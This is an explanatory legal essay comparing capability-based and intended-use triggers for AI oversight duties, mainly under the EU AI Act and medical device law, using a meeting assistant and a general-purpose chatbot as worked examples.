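# Capability-based and intended-use triggers for AI oversight duties

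## What can set off an oversight duty

An oversight duty is a legal obligation to keep a technology under some form of control. For artificial intelligence (AI), it can require a person to supervise the system while it runs, or a company to test the system before sale, report its failures or obtain a licence. Every such duty needs a trigger, the fact that makes it apply. AI law relies mainly on two kinds. A capability trigger depends on what a system can do, regardless of how anyone plans to use it. An intended-use trigger depends on what the provider or the deployer intends the system to be used for. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer.

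Current law uses both kinds of trigger. Product law in the European Union (EU) relies heavily on intended use, as do most duties under the EU's AI Act of 2024. German labour law relies on capability when an employer introduces equipment that could monitor staff. Export control combines official lists of technical parameters with rules about suspicious uses and customers. Rules for the most powerful AI models often use the amount of training computation as a stand-in for capability. The choice of trigger matters most when what a system can do differs from what it is intended to do. This happens constantly with general-purpose AI, because a system bought for one task can usually do many others.

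### Trigger and duty

A trigger determines whether a duty applies, not how heavy the duty is. People who argue about one are often worried about the other. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) separates the two, using American examples. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The duties were to write a safety plan and to take reasonable care against mass casualties or damage above $500 million. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, had a trigger based on intended use. It would have applied to AI that made decisions with a material effect on people's access to banking, insurance, jobs and the like, and it would have required developers, distributors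 and all but small business users to write risk plans and impact assessments.

On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a Texas employer might have had to complete an impact assessment for using a language model to draft a job description, so the bill about uses could have been the more burdensome of the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan are defending their own proposal, a trigger based on the company (for instance, spending of more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development) rather than on models or uses. But even if they are wrong about the Texas bill, either trigger can carry a light duty or a heavy one. They describe a range from disclosure to the site licences and continuous inspections of nuclear power.

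In AI law, "oversight" most often means human supervision. Article 14 of the AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems, the category that carries most of the Act's duties. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications of language models, lists human supervision among the Act's core obligations, alongside monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents. Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety law, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

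Comparing triggers requires a broader definition of oversight that also includes testing, reporting, licensing and consulting people before a system affects them. In Germany, employers consult staff through the works council, the elected body that represents employees in an establishment. These duties apply at different times, which limits what can trigger them. An incident report can only follow an incident, but a duty to consult staff before a system is introduced needs a trigger that can be identified before the system is running.

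### Five possible triggers

A shop might hang a camera over its door. The manufacturer sells the camera for counting customers, but its software can also recognise faces. At least five facts about this camera could set off an oversight duty.

A capability trigger requires only that a system have a certain ability, such as a camera's ability to recognise faces. The manufacturer can supply evidence of that ability from its specifications and tests, or an outside laboratory can, before anyone buys the camera. But testers can miss abilities they don't look for, and a system's abilities can grow after the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that newer language models do better on many tasks when they get more computing time to work out an answer, so the same model is more capable in one setting than in another. Legislators may therefore prefer a quantity they can count, such as training computation,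 though how well it tracks ability is a separate question.

The evidence for an intended-use trigger is mostly words, such as the manufacturer's manual and brochure. Both exist before the sale, and a regulator can read them in an afternoon. The weakness is that the manufacturer, which would bear the duty, also writes the evidence. If the shop's intention counts instead, the evidence exists by the time the shop introduces the camera, but it may never have been written down.

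A trigger based on reasonably foreseeable use relies on predicting what people will do with a product. For example, shopkeepers who lose stock to thieves will be tempted to try the face recognition, whatever the brochure recommends. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope and definitions* reproduces such a rule from the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which covers goods that consumers will probably use, "even if not intended for them". The AI Act has a related concept, reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers, regulators and courts can all supply evidence of foreseeable use before the sale, from experience with similar products, but they can disagree about it, and almost any use looks foreseeable after an accident.

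Actual use is easier to establish, because the shop's settings and logs will usually show whether it has run face recognition. But the shop holds those records, the manufacturer may never see them, and they begin only after the camera is installed.

The last fact is an outcome, in which the software makes a false match and a guard injures an innocent customer. Outcomes trigger the AI Act's reporting duty. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's page of definitions, lists the events that count as a "serious incident", including death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Victims, doctors and deployers can testify to such events with some confidence, but this trigger comes later than all the others.

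*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) links what a ban targets to the evidence and enforcement it requires. A ban on a capability implies testing beforehand, a ban on a use implies policing what people do, and a ban on an outcome implies incident reports and liability. The survey covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. It finds that prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, and concludes that enforcement in these places waits until harm has occurred. That seems right for actual use, but less clearly so for a declared purpose, which an authority can check before the first sale. The paper's category of "use" does not separate the two. The count also covers only prohibitions, so it may not apply to duties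 of supervision or consultation.

A statute can use more than one fact to trigger an oversight duty. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a guide to drafting definitions of the most advanced models, treats technical inputs, measured capability and deployment context as elements that a drafter may combine.

### Whose intention counts

The manufacturer and the shop may intend different uses for the same camera, so a law with an intended-use trigger has to specify whose intention counts. In the AI Act, it is mostly the provider's. The Act's central term, "intended purpose", means the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the main duty on misuse for deployers of high-risk systems is to follow the provider's instructions. They are not required to anticipate new malicious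 uses, such as someone hijacking an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) to make it act outside its intended scope.

Data protection law places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For a bought-in system, that is usually the deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes from this that an organisation that lets an AI agent work out purposes and methods has still decided them, because choosing to use the agent is a decision about both. On this view, a deployer still has the controller's duties even if it had no particular purpose in mind.

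Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban takes into account the intentions of both providers and deployers. A provider breaks it by supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. Even without that intention, a provider breaks it if the system lacks adequate safeguards and its design or capabilities make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such material. The ban does not itself impose an oversight duty, but a legislature could build an oversight trigger the same way.

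Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasoning. The legislators did not want to stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images, or to catch a deployer who uses a badly protected system lawfully or produces a forbidden image by accident. This division of labour is sensible enough, since the provider can build in a filter and the deployer knows what it is trying to make.

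Whichever party the law chooses, people within a company may have different intentions. Its engineers may have wanted something different from its sales staff. Courts and regulators can instead infer intention "objectively", from evidence that an outsider can check, starting with documents. If the brochure for the door camera promises to spot known shoplifters, the manufacturer will struggle to argue that its engineers only wanted to count people. For the shop, the equivalent documents are the purchase order and any internal policy.

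Conduct can outweigh documents as evidence of intended use. A shop that uploads photographs of 300 suspected thieves intends to recognise faces, even if its written policy mentions only counting. The functions it switched on and the people it gave access to are also evidence of its intent.

Courts can go further and infer the purpose from the capability alone. German labour courts do this under a test called objective suitability, which treats a device as intended for monitoring if it is able to monitor, whatever the employer wants. An intended-use trigger applied this way is effectively a capability trigger. The word "intended" in a statute is therefore not enough to tell a reader which kind of trigger it contains; the reader also has to know what evidence the courts accept.

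### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A trigger can cover too many cases or too few, and even one that covers the right cases can be hard to apply. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) calls a legal definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulation, given the regulation's purpose, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that it should have covered. He adds a practical requirement that people be able to tell with little effort, from information they typically have, whether a case falls under the definition.

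To illustrate the trade-off, suppose employers in a country use 1,000 AI systems, 50 of which are used harmfully. A capability trigger applies to the 400 systems that have a listed ability that can cause harm, including 48 of the 50. The other two cause harm through an ability that nobody had thought to list. An intended-use trigger applies to the 60 systems whose providers declare a sensitive purpose, including 30 of the 50.

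| Trigger | Systems under the duty | Harmful uses covered | Harmless uses covered (over-inclusion) | Harmful uses missed (under-inclusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 400 | 48 | 352 | 2 |
| Intended use | 60 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

The capability trigger puts 340 more systems under the duty than the intended-use trigger and reaches 18 more harmful uses, or about 19 extra duties for each extra harmful use. If the duty is a notice and a meeting costing €500, reaching each additional harmful use costs about €9,400. If it is a licence costing €50,000, the figure is about €940,000. If the duty prevents harm only half the time, the cost of each harm avoided is double that. Someone could therefore consistently favour the capability trigger for consultation and the intended-use trigger for licensing.

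A legislature has to guess at the table's last three columns, because nobody knows which 50 systems are harmful until employers have used them. The phrase "given what the regulation is for" creates a second difficulty, because the amount of over-inclusion depends on the regulation's aim, and much of the argument about over-broad triggers is about which aim to adopt. If the aim is to prevent harmful use, covering the 352 harmless systems is a mistake. If it is to give employees a say before equipment that could watch them arrives, the law was meant to cover systems that could watch them but never do, and much of the over-inclusion disappears.

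Real counts are harder to find, but Bello y Villarino et al. examined automated decision systems in government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, and found that three-fifths of those rated high-risk under the state's framework did not meet the EU's definition of AI. This large-scale under-inclusion arises before any trigger in the table is reached, because none of the Act's triggers apply to a system outside that definition.

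### The meeting assistant

An employer buys an AI assistant to write the minutes of meetings. The contract and the provider's instructions cover only this use. The assistant turns speech into text, attaches a name to each statement and keeps the transcript, and staff can ask it questions in ordinary language. Nobody has asked it to judge anyone, and the employer sincerely does not plan to. But a manager could at any time ask it to rate each speaker's contribution from 1 to 10, and it would return a list of names with scores.

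Products close to this are in ordinary office use. Microsoft's help page for Copilot, the assistant in its Teams meeting software, describes summaries that include who spoke and what they said, and suggests asking about holes in a named participant's argument. *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, a German article by the law firm CMS on works councils and AI, discusses the same product and notes that automatic minutes let even third parties trace who said what. It advises employers to establish which monitoring of staff a system makes possible and, separately, which monitoring they want to use.

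Copilot's willingness to rate people has depended on a setting. By default, according to Microsoft's developer documentation, it answered every type of question about a meeting. Administrators could turn on a limited mode for a chosen group, which blocked answers to certain questions about emotions, behaviour or judgments of people. Office 365 IT Pros' *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (2026) reports that Microsoft extended the block to all users in March 2026. Microsoft thus changed the tool's abilities for every customer at once, while employers' purposes stayed the same. A provider could reverse such a change just as easily.

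The assistant in the example has no such block. The employer or the provider might owe an oversight duty from the day the assistant goes into service, when it has produced only meeting minutes. Or the duty might begin only with a later event, which could be a new line in the provider's brochure, a manager's plan, the first request for a rating, or a dismissal based on a rating.

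## Intended purpose in medical device law and the EU AI Act

Whether the meeting assistant is subject to an oversight duty under the AI Act depends mostly on what its provider has written about it. EU legislators took this approach from product safety law. Courts have developed it furthest for medical devices, because hospitals, laboratories and gyms use similar equipment and only some of it needs medical certification.

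### Medical devices: purpose before ability

The leading European case concerned ActiveTwo, an instrument that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012) describes it as a tool for cognitive science research that its Dutch manufacturer, BioSemi, had not designed for diagnosis or treatment. Neurologists and cardiologists record the same kinds of signal from patients. A competitor, Brain Products, sued BioSemi in Germany, arguing that ActiveTwo needed certification as a medical device regardless of its intended use. Brain Products lost at trial and on appeal, according to Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole*, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice had doubts and referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

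The doubts came from the wording of the directive then in force, which defined a medical device by a list of purposes. Most were plainly medical, such as diagnosing disease, but one was the investigation of a physiological process, which fits recording brain waves. But in November 2012 (C-219/11, *Brain Products*), the Court ruled that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The Court reasoned that otherwise sports equipment that measures how an organ is working would need medical certification for no good reason.

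The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, made the stronger argument that a broader reading would make it impossible to market products designed for research, as William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices* reports. Certification requires a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, and a research instrument has no patient to benefit. This objection applies to combining a capability trigger with that certification requirement, so a legislature could keep the broad trigger and write a different test for research equipment.

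The Advocate General added that if a product's very nature shows that it is solely for medical purposes, it is a medical device even if the manufacturer describes it as something else. Building Better Healthcare attributes this point to the ruling, but it comes from his opinion, which does not bind the Court. This limit would stop a company from avoiding device law by selling pacemakers as curiosities. It does little about products with a real non-medical use, such as ActiveTwo or an assistant that writes minutes.

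The Court extended this reasoning to software in *Snitem* (2017). The program in that case warned doctors about contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2018), the Court set two conditions, one about the software's objective and one about the action it performs. The manufacturer had to intend a specifically medical purpose, so use in a hospital was not enough on its own.

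In July 2026 the Court applied a similar double test in *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24) to a much simpler object, a blank plastic wristband on which hospital staff could print a patient's name or a barcode. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) reports that the manufacturer, Zebra Technologies, had advertised the wristbands with statistics on medical errors and a reminder to give the right patient the right medication. A German fair-competition association argued that the distributor should have checked the wristbands for the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

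The Court discounted most of this advertising because it described the problem of medical errors rather than a medical use of the wristband. It also found that a blank band could not perform a medical function by itself, since a name badge would identify the patient just as well. To count as a medical device, a product therefore needs both a medical purpose in the manufacturer's information and an objective ability to serve that purpose. Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device* gives the same interpretation of the judgment.

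Capability thus matters in EU device law, but as an additional requirement that can only narrow the category. Osborne Clarke adds that a manufacturer cannot take a product outside the rules by deleting medical language if the product meets the definition. That must be right if the remaining materials, or the nature of the product, still point to a medical use. If they don't, *Brain Products* suggests that deleting the language does take the product outside the rules.

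### Objective intent in the United States

American regulators can draw on more evidence. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, defines a device's intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from labels, advertisements and conversations, and from the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. For example, it may consider whether the company knows that customers use the product for a purpose not on the label. Since a 2021 amendment, however, the FDA does not treat a company as intending a new use solely because it knows that doctors are using its authorised device in an unapproved way.

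If BioSemi had sold ActiveTwo mainly to neurology wards, the FDA could have used those sales as evidence of intended use, even if BioSemi's website described the device only as a research instrument. The European definition of intended purpose, by contrast, covers only information that the manufacturer supplies.

In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, the maker of a fitness band that estimates blood pressure. WHOOP presented the feature as a wellness tool. The FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature was a medical device. On this reasoning, designing a product to produce a certain kind of number is nearly enough to prove its intended use. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position in new guidance on wellness products. A non-invasive wearable can now report blood pressure without medical authorisation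 if the company intends the figure solely for wellness and meets further conditions. The guidance changed which products count as medical devices without amending the regulation, because the FDA changed the weight it gives to a product's design as evidence of intended use.

### How the AI Act defines purpose

The AI Act follows the European model. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by the provider's own documents and statements, including what they say about "the specific context and conditions of use", as quoted on the European Commission's page of definitions. Medical device law uses similar materials, with the label and the clinical evaluation in place of technical documentation. Neither definition includes the customer's plans, and both include the system's abilities only as the provider describes them.

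Technical documentation, one of these sources, is often missing because the Act requires it only for high-risk systems. A provider that considers its product harmless may have only a help page and a brochure.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how to interpret a provider's materials. Providers should describe the system's functions and uses unambiguously, and any limits should be concrete and consistent across all materials. Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote that use. If the terms for the meeting assistant rule out staff appraisal but a demonstration video shows a manager sorting a team by "engagement", the exclusion fails on the Commission's reading. Without the video, and with instructions that cover only taking minutes,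 the exclusion would probably hold. This method works better for products with a definite function than for systems that a provider offers for almost any use.

The Commission published its draft high-risk guidelines on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (*Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, 2026). Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. Providers classify their own systems under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities.

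### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Medical devices are on the list of regulated products, so the case law on devices directly affects which AI this route covers. Software that analyses brain signals purely for research would not be a medical device under *Brain Products*, so it would not be high-risk on that basis under the AI Act.

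On this route, a component can qualify as a safety component because its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or because its failure would endanger people or property. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI to clarify that AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, AI that a lift manufacturer adds only to make the ride smoother is still a safety component if a fault in it could injure passengers.

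The second route is Annex III of the EU AI Act, a list of sensitive uses. Its employment entry has two parts, both beginning "AI systems intended to be used". Part (a) covers recruitment and selection. Part (b) covers making decisions on working terms, promotion and dismissal; allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or traits; and monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour.

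*AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025) cites an OECD survey in which over 70% of managers reported that their companies had at least one automated tool for directing, tracking or assessing staff. Not all of these tools are AI, and those that are must still meet the intended-purpose test.

The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples of workplace systems that are and are not covered. A shift scheduler that gives the most important shifts to the highest-performing workers is covered. So is a law firm's tool that assigns work using a score based partly on billed hours and how quickly associates answer emails. But a courier company's system that follows parcels and alerts an employee when one leaves its expected route is not covered. The Commission considers any monitoring of workers "incidental", because the system's purpose is to keep deliveries running smoothly.

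However, the parcels travel with particular drivers, so a manager who compared the route data with the duty roster could probably see whose parcels went astray most often. A capability trigger for monitoring would probably cover this system, but the Commission's test excludes it as long as the stated purpose is believable.

The examples also rely on facts outside the provider's documents. Several describe what a company does with a system and how this affects workers. In one, a tutoring platform's software suspends tutors whose score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and can later deactivate their accounts permanently. The Commission treats this as termination because tutors can no longer accept lessons, whatever the platform calls it. The platform's practice is good evidence of the provider's purpose if the platform built the software. But if it bought the software, the Commission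 is relying on the deployer's conduct, which Article 3(12) does not mention.

### The exceptions and the profiling rule

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still avoid high-risk status. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 6*, it must pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. This exception is available if the system is intended to do one of the following:

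- perform a narrow procedural task, such as checking a job applicant's bar membership against an official register;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as polishing the language of a finished document;
- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, such as auditing old hiring decisions for bias;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

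The boundaries between these conditions are loose. The Commission's employment page cites the condition for preparatory tasks for a tool that sorts information from CVs into a database, even though it describes the tool as performing a narrow procedural task.

All four conditions depend on what the system is intended to do, which gives a provider a reason to understate the system's role. To discourage this, the Act requires a provider that relies on the exception to document its assessment before sale, register the system and show the assessment to authorities on request. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept these duties.

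The exception also does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The wording for this rule is "performs profiling", whereas all four conditions use "intended to". A background-check tool that gives applicants a risk score is therefore high-risk, however small a part its provider intends it to play in the hiring decision.

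The profiling rule applies only to systems that Annex III already covers, although it looks like a capability trigger, or at least one based on what a system actually does. When the meeting assistant rates ten colleagues from 1 to 10, it is profiling them in the ordinary sense of the definition. But if its provider intended it only to write minutes, Annex III never covered it, so there is no exception for the profiling rule to remove.

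The provider of the assistant does not have to document or register its reasoning either, because that duty also applies only to systems in Annex III. An authority can check the register for doubtful claims to an exception, but it has no comparable list of providers that decided Annex III did not cover their systems at all. Those decisions could include the more serious mistakes.

### The duties that follow

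Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Bauer (2026) summarises it in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A system that only lets a recruiter click "accept" on a ranking of candidates would not meet this standard.

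Authorities will find it easier to check that a company has appointed and trained an overseer than that the overseer can catch mistakes. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, illustrates the problem with an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

A provider cannot avoid high-risk status by promising human supervision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification because it does not change the system's purpose or area of use. Supervision is instead a condition for complying with the rules.

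Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an employer that deploys a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Before using the system at work, the employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives. The article does not give them a right to agree or refuse. *Recital 92* leaves in place any stronger consultation rights under other EU or national law.

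If an assistant's intended purpose is to write minutes, Articles 14 and 26 do not require anyone to design it for oversight, appoint an overseer or notify the workers' representatives. Data protection law may still require the employer to tell staff how it uses their data. Yusifli, a doctoral researcher who has studied how the Act treats workplace AI, objects to making the Act's duties depend on preconditions. She argues that a framework built for product safety does not deal with the unequal power of employers and workers. Her objection has force here because the provider chooses the purpose and the employer chooses the product, and the Act gives workers no role in either choice.

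### Foreseeable misuse

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, as well as intended use, when they assess risks and design human oversight. For example, a provider of a tool for ranking job applicants should consider that managers may use the scores to choose whom to dismiss.

But the European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Misuse therefore adds to the duties for a system that is already high-risk, but does not normally make a system high-risk. Even if the provider of the meeting assistant knows that some managers will ask for ratings, it has no duties under Article 14 as long as it does not present the assistant for that use.

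The ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent can apply to a provider because of foreseeable results. The legislators could have written a similar rule into the employment entry in Annex III but did not.

### When someone changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party can take on a provider's duties after a system is sold. This happens if the third party puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

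The last of these is the Act's main remedy for the meeting assistant. If the employer turns the assistant into a tool for appraising staff, its intention as deployer counts, and it becomes the system's provider. The employer must then manage the risks, write the technical documentation, assess whether the system conforms to the Act and ensure that people can oversee it.

The original provider is no longer responsible for that system, but it normally has to help the new provider. Under the version of Article 25 in the European Union's Omnibus, it must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing. A breach can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The original provider does not have to provide this help if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. Most providers of office software have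 good reason to include that restriction. An employer that ignores it would have to document and assess a system it did not build, without a right to the original provider's documentation.

It is also unclear when a new use becomes a new purpose. Article 3(12) defines the purpose by the provider's materials, which a deployer does not write. One manager asking the assistant for ratings once looks like misuse. If the personnel department tells every manager to attach ratings to annual reviews, it has surely changed the purpose. The case is harder to classify if a team leader asks for ratings every month and keeps them in a private file. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle such cases.

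The rule will be difficult to enforce even in clear cases. The change of purpose can consist of an internal email and a few typed questions, which neither the original provider nor an authority would see. Workers may learn of it only if the employer recognises its new status as a provider and informs them. The trigger therefore depends heavily on the employer's honesty, yet the employer has the most to lose by reporting the change. It would take on most of the work of a software manufacturer, but would face no consequences for keeping quiet unless somebody found out.

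A new ability alone does not trigger Article 25. An update could let an AI assistant rate people without changing its stated purpose. For example, if Microsoft removed Copilot's block on judging meeting participants, Copilot would not become high-risk unless Microsoft also presented it as a way to evaluate staff. The rule on substantial modification would not apply, because it covers only systems that are already high-risk.

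### The timetable

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin. It postponed the classification rules along with Articles 14, 25 and 26:

| High-risk systems | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III, including employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

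According to the European Union's official text, the reason was delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Without the standards, providers would have had to work out for themselves what effective human oversight requires in practice.

Many high-risk systems will remain outside the rules after these dates, because a system already on the market when its rules begin is covered only once its design changes significantly. A system counts as on the market from the first sale of its type and model. A company that lawfully sells one copy of a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design in 2028 without meeting the high-risk duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

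For these older systems, a change in design triggers the duties, rather than the intended purpose. It is unclear how this applies to an employer that buys the meeting assistant in 2027 and starts using it for appraisals in 2028. The employer could argue that the exemption applies because the design is the same. An authority could reply that the exemption covers only systems that were high-risk when they came onto the market, and that this one became high-risk later, when the employer changed its purpose.

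## General-purpose AI systems and the limits of a declared purpose

A trigger based on intended purpose works well for a product with one main use, because the provider can state that use and an authority can check whether the statement is believable. But the same general-purpose chatbot drafts letters, explains tax forms, corrects computer code and, if a manager pastes in 40 CVs, ranks the applicants. It has no main use, so an honest description of its purpose would have to include whatever the customer wants to do with it.

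For a chatbot, some of the distinctions between products in the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems depend on how the user words a request. Software that writes job descriptions, for example, is exempt if it works from a recruiter's own list of tasks and skills, because that is a narrow procedural task. If it works out the necessary qualifications itself, it is high-risk. A recruiter who uses a chatbot moves from the first case to the second by leaving out the list.

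Software that compares CVs with a vacancy is high-risk under the Act when it ranks applicants for a recruiter, but falls outside the Act's list of sensitive uses when an applicant uses it to improve a CV. A chatbot makes much the same comparison for both, and its provider may have no reliable way to tell whether a recruiter or an applicant is asking.

### How general-purpose AI entered the Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no category for general-purpose AI. It sorted systems by the risk of their uses, so a general-purpose system would have become high-risk only when someone gave it a high-risk purpose.

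The December 2022 negotiating position of the Council, which represents the member states, would have extended high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk one, leaving the Commission to work out the details later. This was close to a capability trigger, but a provider could avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith. The exclusion would fail if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

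AI companies had opposed this approach while the Council was still drafting it. OpenAI sent EU officials a paper in September 2022, which TIME published the following June. In it, OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although someone could put its capabilities to high-risk uses. This is the basic case for an intended-use trigger, and it suited OpenAI, which preferred to leave the duties to its customers.

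Legal scholars criticised both designs. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, objected to the original design because developers don't build generative AI for a specific context or specific conditions of use. Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, objected to the Council's version. They argued that large models are so versatile that nearly all of them could serve at least one high-risk use. In their view, a provider that knows this can hardly exclude every such use in good faith, so the exemption for doing so would rarely help.

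The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the Council and the European Parliament added during the negotiations. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. But a chatbot is a system built on a model, so whether it is high-risk still depends on its intended purpose. The Act does not explain how to determine the intended purpose of a system that its provider sells for any use. The final classification test omits the Council's rule on exclusions, but the Commission's guidance includes a similar one.

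### The rule on broadly presented systems

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines covers systems that providers present as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". The Commission treats high-risk uses as part of such a system's intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk, unless the provider's materials consistently restrict what the system is for or rule out those uses. This applies especially to uses that the system can perform and that a provider could reasonably expect. A high-risk use does not have to be the main one. For uses that involve evaluating people, the Commission says explicitly that one purpose among several is enough.

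The relevant materials include contracts, terms of service and usage policies, although Article 3(12) of the Act names none of these in its definition of intended purpose. Considering these documents can help providers, who usually write their exclusions in them, but it can also count against a provider whose usage policy permits a sensitive use.

All of this is draft text, and the Commission can still reword paragraph 12 before it adopts the final version. The Commission was due to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026 but did not publish the draft until May because it wanted to include comments from an earlier round of engagement, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July.

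Smith (2026) writes in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that paragraph 12 of the Act's text changes the assumptions some had been making about general-purpose assistants. The law firm DLA Piper makes an assumption of this kind in its article, which states that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose by choosing what to do with it, and may therefore take on the provider's duties. The European Commission, however, says that the provider defines the intended use and must assess it before the first sale. Later in the article, DLA Piper recognises that paragraph 12 effectively creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems.

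### One chatbot, three descriptions

Suppose a company sells the same chatbot to businesses under three descriptions. The chatbot will rank 40 CVs for anyone who asks, whichever description it was sold under.

In the first version, the website offers the chatbot as "an assistant for any task at work" and the terms of use exclude no uses. The chatbot can rank job applicants, and any provider could foresee that managers will try this. Under paragraph 12, the chatbot is therefore high-risk from the start, even if no customer ever uses it for hiring.

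Hiring is also only one of the uses on the Act's list. The chatbot can mark exams and assess loan applications, so the provider would have to manage risks and design human oversight for uses it never planned. Employers that buy the chatbot would take on the deployer's duties too, and paragraph 12 doesn't exempt those that only want help with emails.

In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, a member of the roughly 180-member AI Act Advisory Forum that advises the Commission, suggests a milder outcome in which a provider could comply for only the high-risk parts of a system. That would be a sensible way to apply the rule, but in paragraph 12 the Commission classifies the whole system and does not mention parts.

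In the second version, the website is the same but the terms of use forbid using the chatbot for hiring. The chatbot is still high-risk because it can recommend whom to promote or dismiss, which the Act lists separately from recruitment, and it can mark exams. To avoid high-risk status, the provider would have to exclude every listed use that the chatbot could feasibly serve.

It is unclear whether the exclusion works even for hiring. The European Commission wants limits on use to be coherent "across all materials", and a provider's promise on its website to help with any task doesn't fit well with terms that forbid one. But the Commission rejects a bare exclusion where the provider's presentation "effectively provides for or promotes" the excluded use, and a general slogan arguably does neither. The stricter reading looks safer for the provider. If the provider also states the exclusion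 on its website and in the instructions, and gives no examples that involve choosing staff, the exclusion would probably hold.

The wording of the exclusion also matters, because a clause that permits hiring on a condition does not exclude it. Many companies would be tempted to write that customers may use the chatbot for hiring only if a person makes the final decision. Such a clause would be good evidence that the provider intends the chatbot for hiring, and a promise of human supervision does not change a system's classification.

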